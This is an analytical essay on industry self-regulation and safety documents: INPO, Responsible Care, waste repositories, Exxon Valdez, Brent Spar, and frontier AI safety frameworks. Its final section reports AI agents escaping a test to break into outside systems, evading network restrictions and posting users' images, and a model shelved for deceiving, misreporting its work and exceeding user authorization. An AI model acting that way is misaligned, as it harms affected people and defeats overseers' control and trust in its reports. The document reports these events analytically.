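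Around 2010, an INPO inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where they watched people work and tested operators in a simulator. Afterwards INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

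INPO shares the grades with the industry's leaders but not with the public. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures operators against damage to their own plants, also charges less for sites with good grades. In the example above, an insurer could make the precaution worthwhile by raising the premium by more than $30 million for a company that went without it. A company could in principle leave INPO, but it would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and by 2010 none had tried.

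INPO can also suspend a member, but it first applies a good deal of pressure. It describes the procedure in its part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). If a plant's managers don't respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and has not told the regulator, INPO makes sure the regulator finds out.

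INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about them. The federal regulator, which alone had the power to close the plant, eventually ordered it to shut down. A panel of industry figures convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

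INPO probably made reactors safer, but nobody can say by how much. Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews, thought it did, and described safety practice before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling. Operators have since cut emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation a great deal. But every company licensed to run an American reactor has belonged to INPO since it was founded, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since a plant earns more when it runs without interruption. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives the operators most of the credit.

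The arrangement's main weakness for the public is confidentiality. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because the reports stay private, which is plausible. But a family living near a reactor can't find out whether INPO rated it 1 or 4. They can read the regulator's inspection reports, but INPO's standards are often stricter than the regulator's, so those reports may leave out problems that concern INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has also questioned whether a body the industry funds can be impartial.

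### Responsible Care

The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that started in Canada in 1985. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988 or October 1989 (accounts differ) and made it a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

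The American version had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. Members had to achieve an "ongoing reduction" of waste but could choose how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. When King and Lenox wrote, the association could expel members but had expelled none for failing to follow the code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

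To test whether the program worked, King and Lenox used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. Their data cover 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The association had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox compared them with the rest of the chemical industry.

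Pounds of pollution are a poor measure, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. The researchers therefore divided each release by the amount of that chemical that counts as an emergency when a company spills it:

weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ emergency threshold in pounds)

The threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. A plant that released 2 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 2 + 1 = 3. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

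Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, which makes sense if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than similar companies outside the program. This fits adverse selection, though a polluting company may also join because it wants help.

Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. It disappeared when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that the program failed to speed up members' improvement is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it slowed it is weak. However, economists who later compared plants over 1988–2001 estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

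Responsible Care may also have changed the companies outside it. Members were supposed to check the environmental record of their suppliers and customers, and campaigners may have turned their attention to companies that had not joined. King and Lenox found that the rest of the industry started improving faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. If the program caused this, comparing members with non-members understates its effect. But it would be odd for a code to improve only the companies that had not adopted it, and the government had also just begun to publish each plant's releases, which put pressure on all companies.

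The program also aimed to prevent accidents. Another comparison, using data from before outside certification, found that members had far fewer accidents than similar non-members. This finding and King and Lenox's could both be right, because companies may have more reason to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. An explosion damages the whole industry's reputation, while a plant that emits slightly more than it should rarely makes the news.

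### Does outside certification help?

The industry changed the program in response to criticism. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security program with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed an outside auditor to certify its management system.

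King later wrote, as quoted in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report had credited his research with directly helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". Studies of what happened after 2005 are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both studies compared changes at members' plants with changes at non-members' plants and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join.

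The lack of a significant result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from certification, which would be hard to detect because serious accidents are rare. But if certification had transformed the program, these studies should probably have found some sign of it. My best guess is that the auditors checked companies' systems for setting targets rather than the targets themselves, and a company with an excellent system can still set itself easy targets.

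King and Lenox thought INPO had done better because it had the backing of the federal regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO is also smaller, with 22 members today, whereas the chemical association had about 180. Regulation protected electricity companies from much of the competition that chemical companies faced, so an operator could lend a rival its best engineers without losing customers. An industry with many competing companies and a weak regulator would have trouble copying INPO, even with good inspectors.

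### Asking a town to take the waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, a problem that good inspections don't solve. A country usually plans to bury the fuel from all its reactors in one place, so a town that accepts a repository has to trust the whole industry and its regulator. Finland and Sweden gave municipalities a veto. The United States gave Nevada a right to object, but Congress overrode the objection.

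| | Eurajoki, Finland | Östhammar, Sweden | Yucca Mountain, Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse | The municipality | The municipality, though the government could override it in exceptional cases | The state, though Congress could override it |
| Formal response | Council voted 20–7 in favor, January 2000 | Council voted 38–7 in favor, October 2020 | Governor objected, April 2002; Congress overrode him that July |
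| Public support | About 60% of residents in the late 1990s | About 80% of residents in the developer's surveys | Large majorities of Nevadans opposed, though the host county's government was in favor |
| Existing power reactors | In the municipality | In the municipality | None in the state |
| Progress | Repository built; operating license applied for in 2021 | Construction started in January 2025 | Licensing hearings suspended since 2011 |

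In Finland, the nuclear operators' waste company, Posiva, studied four municipalities in detail before it applied in 1999 to build a repository for spent fuel at Eurajoki. After Eurajoki's council agreed, the government approved the plan in principle, and parliament ratified it in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3. Posiva got its construction license in 2015. The safety regulator missed its original deadline of 2023 for reviewing the operating license, but the project is further along than any other of its kind.

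Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, faced protests when it drilled test holes in the 1980s, and in 1992 it asked municipalities to volunteer instead. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, allowed preliminary studies and then rejected the idea in referendums in 1995 and 1997. SKB then looked mostly near reactors, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn. The government approved the repository in January 2022, and SKB expects to start burying fuel there in the late 2030s.

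The American process also began with several candidate sites, but in 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain. The department applied for a license in 2008 and tried to withdraw the application in 2010, after a new president had taken office. A licensing board refused the withdrawal, then suspended the hearings in September 2011 because money was running out. A court made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission resume its technical review. In January 2015 the commission's staff finished a five-volume safety evaluation and recommended against authorizing construction because the department still lacked certain land and water rights. Nevada controls the water permits and had refused to grant them, so the state could still obstruct the project after losing in Congress. According to the commission, the hearings remain suspended as of 2026.

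The veto alone does not explain acceptance, because Storuman and Malå could also refuse a repository and did. The municipalities that said yes already had reactors, and many residents had worked at the plant or knew someone who did. In the Finnish surveys, support was also higher in the two candidate towns with reactors than in the two without. Still, people may well be more willing to consider a repository if they know they can refuse it, and a veto at least makes clear whom the developer has to ask, much as free, prior and informed consent does for Indigenous peoples.

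Money may also have helped. In 1999, Posiva agreed to lease an old mansion from Eurajoki and to help finance a new home for the elderly. In Sweden, SKB's owners promised Östhammar and Oskarshamn investments worth up to 2 billion kronor, with three-quarters going to the town that did not get the repository. Östhammar stood to receive more if it was not chosen, so the money is a poor explanation for why it agreed to host the repository.

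A municipality is also not directly comparable to a state. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, has long had a government willing to host the repository, and it might have accepted the project if the United States had given it the only veto. Nobody knows how a referendum across a whole Swedish region would have gone. Nevada also had an unusually powerful opponent of the project in Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader from 2007 to 2015. The veto probably helped by keeping developers away from places that would have fought them, and familiarity with nuclear power probably explains much of the remaining difference in outcomes.

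### An accident on the other side of the world

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within days the German government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut down temporarily, and they never restarted. At the end of June, parliament voted to close all the others by the end of 2022. The accident had not made Germany's reactors less safe, and their operators had no part in it.

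An essay in IPS Journal rightly attributes Germany's exit from nuclear power to widespread public opposition after Fukushima, but that opposition was much older. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the southwest, and the reactor never opened. A government that included the Green Party agreed with the operators in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and wrote this into law in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in the autumn of 2010, a few months before the accident, despite large protests. Fukushima made that extension politically indefensible. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had run for more than half a century.

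France and Britain kept their reactors after the Fukushima accident, so an accident abroad seems to end acceptance at home mainly where acceptance is already weak. An operator in such a country can't protect itself much by running its own plants well, but it can try to make accidents elsewhere less likely. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to spread inspections like INPO's around the world, though membership didn't prevent the accident at Fukushima, whose operator belonged to the association.

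The German companies at least had a legal claim, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion for lost investments and output. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off Germany's gas. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans said closing them was a mistake.

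## Do safety documents win public acceptance for hazardous industries?

Companies in hazardous industries write many safety documents, mostly for regulators. These documents help companies get and keep their permits. The evidence that they also win over the public is much weaker, partly because companies never publish some of them.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use and setting. For example, the operator of an oil platform might argue that a gas leak would not trap the crew, citing fire tests and evacuation drills. An environmental impact statement predicts how a project will affect its surroundings and compares the project with alternatives. An emergency plan sets out who will do what, and with which equipment, if something goes wrong.

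| | Safety case | Environmental impact statement | Emergency plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The operator or developer | The developer, often through consultants | The operator, sometimes with public agencies |
| Who reads it | A regulator or other reviewer | The permitting agency and the public | Regulators and emergency services |
| What decision it serves | Whether the system may start or keep running | Whether to approve the project, and on what terms | Whether the operator is prepared, and how to respond to an accident |
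| Can the public read it? | Often not | Usually | It varies |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety cases emerged in industries such as energy and petrochemicals, where companies had traditionally shown that a plant was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that a company could follow the rules without thinking hard about what else might go wrong. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, since reviewers are supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the company's argument convinces them otherwise. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but little empirical evidence supports this view, and critics say they can create false confidence.

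Britain began to require safety cases offshore after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators send their safety cases to the regulator, which does not routinely publish them. The crew's safety representatives can see them. The American nuclear regulator posts reactor operators' safety analysis reports without security-sensitive details. In Britain, companies seeking approval for a new reactor design publish most of their safety case and take comments on it, but operators of existing nuclear plants usually don't publish theirs in full.

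An unpublished safety case can't persuade the public directly. At most it persuades a regulator, and people who trust the regulator may then accept the platform. The neighbors' continued worry would therefore be an odd reason to call the safety case a failure.

### An oil spill plan in Alaska

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that some emergency plans, which he called "fantasy documents", have no chance of working and serve mainly as symbols of control. He thought of the phrase on a research trip to Valdez, the Alaskan town where the trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends. He recalled for his publisher, University of Chicago Press, that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

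An organization can write a fantasy document without lying. Guillén (2001), in a review of the book, explains that organizations write such plans when they face a disaster that nobody really knows how to handle, and that they treat it as a larger version of something familiar. An electricity company that often deals with storms may use the same sort of plan for a reactor accident. Regulators, courts, consultants and protesters also influence the plan, so executives don't simply invent it to fool people.

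Clarke's main example is the response to the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Prince William Sound just after midnight on 24 March 1989. Responsibility for the immediate response lay mainly with Alyeska, a company that seven oil companies, including Exxon, had set up to run the pipeline. Alyeska had a 248-page spill plan. State regulators had insisted that it cover a spill of 200,000 barrels. Alyeska objected, and began its two pages on such a spill by stating that one was "highly unlikely". Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* compares the plan with what happened.

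| | Alyeska's plan for 200,000 barrels | The *Exxon Valdez* spill, about 260,000 barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 5-knot winds and low waves | Calm at first, then 70-mph winds by the third day |
| Boom (floating barriers) | On site within five hours | Around the tanker after at least 35 hours |
| Dispersant (chemicals that break up oil) | Presumably in use within 9 to 17 hours, as for a smaller spill | 4,000 gallons on hand, when the response needed nearly 500,000 |
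| Coordination | All agencies informed and working together | Disputes over who was in charge |
| Result | 65% of the oil recovered at sea or from the shore | Almost 1,100 miles of oiled shoreline within two weeks |

Five separate plans covered an oil spill in Prince William Sound when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. But Alyeska's only barge for carrying boom was empty that night because the company was about to replace it, and reloading it took hours. *We were always re-organizing* (Harrald, Cohn and Wallace, 1992) describes confusion and conflict as the response took shape.

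Alyeska had roughly the weather it had planned for, with water reportedly "as calm as glass" for the first two days, but it had less than 1% of the dispersant it needed. A faster response could not have made up for that shortage, although some people thought that the plan was sound and that the company had just been too slow to carry it out. Clarke also doubts that any amount of boom could have contained so much oil.

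The plan does seem to have reassured officials. Alaska's environment department had approved it, and its head later said that regulators had put too much trust in the industry. When Coast Guard Vice-Admiral Clyde Robbins heard about the accident, he said it was impossible because "we have the perfect system". The Alaskan case is therefore good evidence that an unrealistic plan can satisfy a regulator, but much weaker evidence that one can win over a fishing village.

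It is also unclear whether the plan made the spill worse. Guillén complains that Clarke sometimes says fantasy documents have no effect and sometimes says they make organizations less careful. Guillén suspects the second is right. Alyeska did become less careful. In the early 1980s, it gave other duties to a team whose only job had been to deal with spills. The plan may have encouraged this, but so may the years without a catastrophic spill.

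One objection to Clarke is that planning can be useful even when the plan is wrong. A crew that has rehearsed for a storm will still know where the pumps are and whom to phone in a fire. Clarke accepts some of this. His book includes disasters that realistic planning made less severe, and he cites nuclear operators' simulator training as a good example of active planning. According to Grist (2010), which interviewed him after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, he applies the term "fantasy documents" to most corporate contingency plans. That seems too broad given his own examples.

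But the benefits of planning come from drills and equipment, and a company can write a plan without paying for either. A regulator would have learned more from inspecting the barge than from reading Alyeska's plan, which said crews would protect Sawmill Bay, the site of an important salmon hatchery, within six hours of even a small spill. No major organization protected the bay for several days, so local fishers pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out.

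### Do dirtier companies write more about the environment?

The spill also gave other oil companies a reason to reassure people. In *Intra-industry environmental disclosures in response to the Alaskan oil spill* (1992), Dennis Patten found that oil companies other than Exxon wrote more about the environment in their annual reports after the accident. The increase was greater at larger companies and at those that owned part of Alyeska. This fits legitimacy theory, according to which companies disclose more when they feel their legitimacy is under threat. It could also have a simpler explanation, which is that investors wanted to know what a spill might cost them.

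Later studies give legitimacy theory mixed support. *Environmental Disclosures in the Oil and Gas Industry* (Alciatore and Callaway Dee, 2006) found that disclosures increased during the 1990s as regulatory pressure grew. But the companies that disclosed the most in 1989 still did so in 1998, so much of the variation between companies seems to reflect settled habits. *Voluntary social reporting in three FTSE sectors* followed five companies from 1975 to 1997 and found that the theory might explain some companies' disclosures but not others'.

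Economists have a rival theory that good performers disclose more to stand out. A refinery that has halved its benzene leaks gains by publishing the figure, and a dirtier competitor can't copy it without lying. The two theories make opposite predictions, and studies have supported both. In 2002 Patten reported that among 131 American companies, those that released more toxic chemicals for their size disclosed more environmental information. In 2008 Peter Clarkson and colleagues studied 191 companies in five polluting industries and found that the cleaner ones disclosed more.

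The two results may be compatible, because Clarkson's team scored disclosures mostly on facts that outsiders could check. A clean company can publish its emissions, while a company in trouble can still write that it cares about clean air. A measure that counts both as "disclosure" would not distinguish between the two companies.

Leaving out bad news matters too. Patten and Crampton (2003), in *Legitimacy and the Internet*, compared the annual reports and web pages of 62 American companies. The web pages added some information, but little of it was negative. Patten and Crampton suspected that the companies were more interested in gaining legitimacy than in being accountable.

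Forcing companies to publish bad news may do more to change their conduct. *Mandatory environmental disclosures in a legitimacy theory context* found that US oil refiners that had to disclose environmental sanctions tended to have fewer violations afterwards. Some of this drop may be chance, since a company will probably do better after an unusually bad year anyway.

These studies all measure what companies write or do, so they can't show whether the writing persuades anyone. The most revealing case on that question is one in which the government had approved the safety documents and the public still said no.

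### Brent Spar

The Brent Spar was a floating oil-storage buoy in the North Sea, about 190 km northeast of Shetland. Shell, which owned it jointly with Exxon, took it out of service in 1991 and began to study how to get rid of it. Ragnar Lofstedt, then a lecturer at the University of Surrey, wrote that the research took three years and cost £1 million. Hansard (1995), the record of Britain's Parliament, lists 14 supporting studies, two of them specifically about disposal on land. Shell's consultants predicted that if the company sank the Spar, it would break up on the seabed, smother the animals beneath it and slowly leak contaminants, but that the effects on the environment would be minimal.

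Shell concluded that sinking the Spar in the deep Atlantic was the "best practicable environmental option", a British standard that balances environmental effects against safety, cost and technical difficulty. The British government agreed and notified other European governments. None objected within 60 days, so Britain issued the license.

Greenpeace activists had boarded the Spar on 30 April 1995, shortly before the final permit came through. Greenpeace's *Brent-Spar-Kampagne* (2015) gives a day-by-day account. Shell obtained a court order and removed the activists by 23 May. The next day, a regional branch of the German Christian Democrats' youth wing was the first organization in Germany to call for a boycott of Shell's filling stations. Churches, trade unions, a hosiery manufacturer and politicians from all the main parties joined the protest. The boycott cut sales at Shell's 1,700 German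 stations by 10–20%, according to Lofstedt. Attackers fire-bombed at least two stations and shot at another, and Greenpeace reminded its supporters that it did not condone violence.

Chancellor Helmut Kohl raised the matter with Britain's prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Canada, but Major stood by the plan. Shell abandoned it on 20 June, when the Spar was about a day from the disposal site. The historian Hacke (2023) writes that Major publicly called the company "wimps".

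Two days earlier, Greenpeace had claimed that there were 5,500 tonnes of oil on board, while Shell had declared about 100 tonnes of oily sludge. Greenpeace's claim was wrong, and in September Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, wrote to Shell to apologize. He said the sampling equipment had stuck in a pipe and never reached the tank, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenpeace Admits Error Against Shell* (1995). Shell's British chairman said there might be as little as 50 tons of oil.

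The boycott of Shell began before the false claim appeared, so the claim probably wasn't what defeated a sound study. In a poll that Greenpeace published on 1 June, 74% of Germans said they were willing to boycott Shell. By 13 June its station operators were complaining of heavy losses, and Kohl spoke to Major on 15 June. Hacke dates the false claim to 16 June, and Greenpeace dates it slightly later. The claim may still have added to the pressure in the last few days.

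In 1998, the countries around the northeast Atlantic banned the dumping of steel oil installations. The same year, workers in Norway began taking the Brent Spar apart, and much of its hull became the foundation of a ferry quay near Stavanger.

### Why the approved study didn't settle the matter

Shell had studied how to dispose of one buoy, but its opponents cared more about whether companies should dump waste at sea at all. Huxham and Sumner (1999) interviewed eight leading participants from Greenpeace, Shell and universities for *Emotion, Science and Rationality*, and none thought the immediate environmental impact was important. A Greenpeace interviewee conceded there would have been some local damage but said this "was never the point".

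The campaigners were worried about the precedent, and with good reason. Shell wanted to keep deep-sea disposal available for up to 50 installations in British waters, and the British government was about to relax its guidelines. Someone could accept every figure in Shell's assessment and still oppose the plan because of the disposals that might follow.

Shell's work also had faults that outsiders might have caught. The company had wrongly described the disposal site as poor in species. A panel of Britain's Natural Environment Research Council blamed Shell's excessive secrecy for letting such errors go uncorrected. Shell finished a full inventory of the Spar's contents only after dropping its plan to sink it. The main assessment had been public since February 1995, but according to Hansard, the energy minister was still considering in July whether commercial confidentiality allowed him to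 release the supporting studies.

In *Water and troubled oil*, the oceanographer Tony Rice (1995) still thought the deep sea was the best place for the Spar, because its effects there would be negligible and its toxic contents could not reach people. He later wrote in *The beached buoy* that Shell had been right but for the wrong reasons.

Another problem was whom the process consulted. Britain had asked other governments and took their silence as agreement. Clarke uses "spurious consensus" for cases where organizations assume that the public shares their view of a risk. He suggests that the more they settle the terms of a decision early, the stronger later opposition will be. Brent Spar fits this hypothesis, though a single case can't confirm it. German drivers had no say over Shell's British permit, but they could buy their gas elsewhere, which put pressure on the company's economic license.

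The journal *Nature* called Shell's reversal "a needless dereliction of rationality". That criticism is fair if the only question was the Spar's effect on the seabed, but whether companies may use the sea for waste depends on values as well as chemistry. In 1998 Shell announced that reusing the Spar was the best practicable environmental option, which is how it had earlier described sinking it. By then, sinking the buoy would have done much more harm to Shell's political standing and reputation, though the buoy itself had changed little.

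Shell responded to its defeat by opening a consultation with experts, campaigners and others in four countries. Yet about two months after the reversal, The Independent reported on a confidential brief in which Shell UK and other oil companies asked public relations firms to help create a climate of opinion that would allow such decisions "without a public backlash". The consultation could change what Shell did with its waste, while the public relations effort was legitimation.

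The company has been more open about retiring the rest of the Brent oil field. Shell (2016) describes ten years of research, comments on the studies from an independent review group, and a ministry review followed by a public consultation. Greenpeace still boarded Shell's rigs again in 2019, because the company planned to leave some structures in the sea. The Dutch government obtained its own evaluation, *Brent Decommissioning Derogation*, which examined, among other things, whether Shell had tried hard enough to find out what was in the old storage cells. Openness can expose mistakes, but easier access to the studies will not change the minds of people who think oil companies should remove everything.

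### Does the information matter, or the author?

Shell at first thought it had to help the public better understand what it was doing. If ignorance had been the problem, people with scientific training should have been more sympathetic to the company. Huxham and Sumner tested this in 1997 by giving 350 students at Napier University in Edinburgh the same short summary of the Brent Spar case and asking for their opinions. Science students answered much like arts students, and students in general favored a ban on all waste disposal at sea. Engineering students were closer to Shell's position, but there were only 24 of them. Every group said it would most trust independent scientists to decide what to do with the Spar.

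British polls from the same period also suggest that the source of a study affects how much people trust it. People had more confidence in scientists working for environmental groups than in those working for industry, and they had the least confidence in government scientists. Shell's studies came from industry and had the government's backing.

The student survey suggests that scientific training does not win people over, but it can't show the effect of reading safety information, because everyone read the same summary. A better test would give randomly chosen people the same text under different authors' names, or different texts under the same name. In their experiment, McCrea and colleagues varied the text of letters from an imaginary mining company. Their results suggest that a company's own information can raise trust slightly, at least if it is about who will keep the company in check.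 But participants had no history with the imaginary company, and readers who already distrust a real one may well discount whatever it sends them.

After the dispute, both sides turned to outsiders. In July 1995, Shell hired Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company, to inventory the Spar. Greenpeace, whose credibility had suffered from its false estimate, set up a research department. According to Deutsche Welle's *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On*, Greenpeace now published a measurement only after two independent laboratories had made it. But outside experts may not remain outsiders for long, as Det Norske Veritas later became part of DNV GL, which wrote the *Brent Field Environmental Statement* for the field's owners.

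## Do AI developers use safety documents to win public acceptance?

Shell and Greenpeace both turned to outsiders to check their figures after Brent Spar. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write their own safety documents and mostly decide how much outsiders may check. There is almost no evidence on whether these documents win public acceptance, and the evidence on whether developers write them for that purpose is mostly indirect. It concerns whom developers write for, when they make promises, whether a promise ever stops them from releasing a model, and whether a reader could tell that they had broken a promise.

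### What developers publish

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it can reliably block such requests. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting, a group of AI companies promised to publish frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve had done so and six had not.

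A system card is the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Oil and nuclear operators already write safety cases, but for AI these are mostly a proposal. In a safety case for a frontier model, the developer would typically argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

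| | Safety framework | System card | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Dangerous capabilities, thresholds, safeguards and who decides | Test results, risks and safeguards for one model | An argument, with evidence, that one model is safe enough |
| Who writes it | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Outside review | A few companies promise a review of whether they follow it | Outside testers sometimes contribute results | Reviewers should challenge it, but they may be the developer's own staff |
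| Release decision | Which test results should delay or stop a release | Usually none, since it explains a decision already made | Whether a model with a dangerous capability may be released |

Developers describe the purpose of their safety documents differently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises to publish test results to "facilitate public awareness of the state of frontier AI capabilities". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called its framework "a first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate protections are in place. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote only that its framework should "complement Google's existing suite of AI responsibility and safety practices", which could describe an internal procedure.

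### Who are the documents for?

Most frameworks don't read like appeals to the public. Amazon spends nearly three pages of its framework on security and names the encryption standards it uses, which probably matters more to a corporate customer than to someone worried about AI. Anthropic promised summaries of its test results to governments, its staff and its board as well as to the public. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful to companies developing their own risk management than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account.

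Developers address a wider audience on their websites. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published by July 2025. They searched each company's site for seven words, including "safety", "trust" and "harm", and took the top 25 results. In these documents, the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, their users and governments, but said little about who would answer for actual harm. They invited collaboration and asked for light regulation, which Anthropic wanted to be "as surgical as possible". Anthropic also compared tests of AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft.

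De and colleagues argue that this language makes the companies look like the natural authorities on AI safety. If they are right, the language legitimates the companies. But their search terms favored pages that talk about trust and harm, and 66 of the 75 documents were blog-style updates or opinion pieces. They acknowledge that their reading is an interpretation and that they can't be certain whom the companies were writing for.

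It is also hard to see what a company could have written to count against that interpretation. When the companies admitted that they couldn't predict everything their models would do, De and colleagues thought the admission gave the companies leeway to fail. A company that claimed it could predict everything would presumably have looked no better to them.

Developers also have a good reason to write for specialists and leave things out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because publishing them could help someone do so. So the technical frameworks are weak evidence of a campaign for public acceptance. The websites are better evidence, though companies in every industry present themselves favorably on theirs.

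### Do promises follow incidents?

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in secret. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation.

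OpenAI later said its agents had also broken into Australia's public health insurance system and targeted the websites of two US government agencies, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company had also found more than 50 cases in which agents posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites.

In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman had promised to do the same. Later that month, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused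 training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools.

OpenAI's promises followed incidents, much as oil companies wrote more about the environment after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But a company that was simply learning from its mistakes would do the same, as American nuclear operators did when they founded INPO.

The content of a pledge is better evidence of sincerity than its date. OpenAI's pause delayed its work and dealt with the problem that had occurred, agents with tools getting past their restrictions. A call for the whole industry to slow down requires nothing of a company until its rivals agree. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and said that if Altman meant what he had said about slowing down, he could "join our ask".

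Companies don't seem to publish or change safety documents only in response to incidents. The twelve frameworks followed a summit, and at least one company weakened its framework around the time it released a model. xAI, which makes the Grok models, included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its draft framework of February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. xAI may have decided that it had set them badly, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

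### Has a document ever stopped a release?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

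OpenAI gave up something of value by stopping the release, because the model was better than earlier ones at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI's decision is evidence that safety testing can stop a release, but it doesn't show that a safety document can. None of the press accounts by Rai, Engadget and Digital Trends cites a clause of OpenAI's framework that required the decision. OpenAI promises in its framework to halt development when a model reaches a critical level of dangerous capability, but the reported problems were with the model's behavior rather than its capability.

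OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses don't want an assistant that lies about its work, and OpenAI was already explaining a series of break-ins. It didn't lose its whole investment, since it plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

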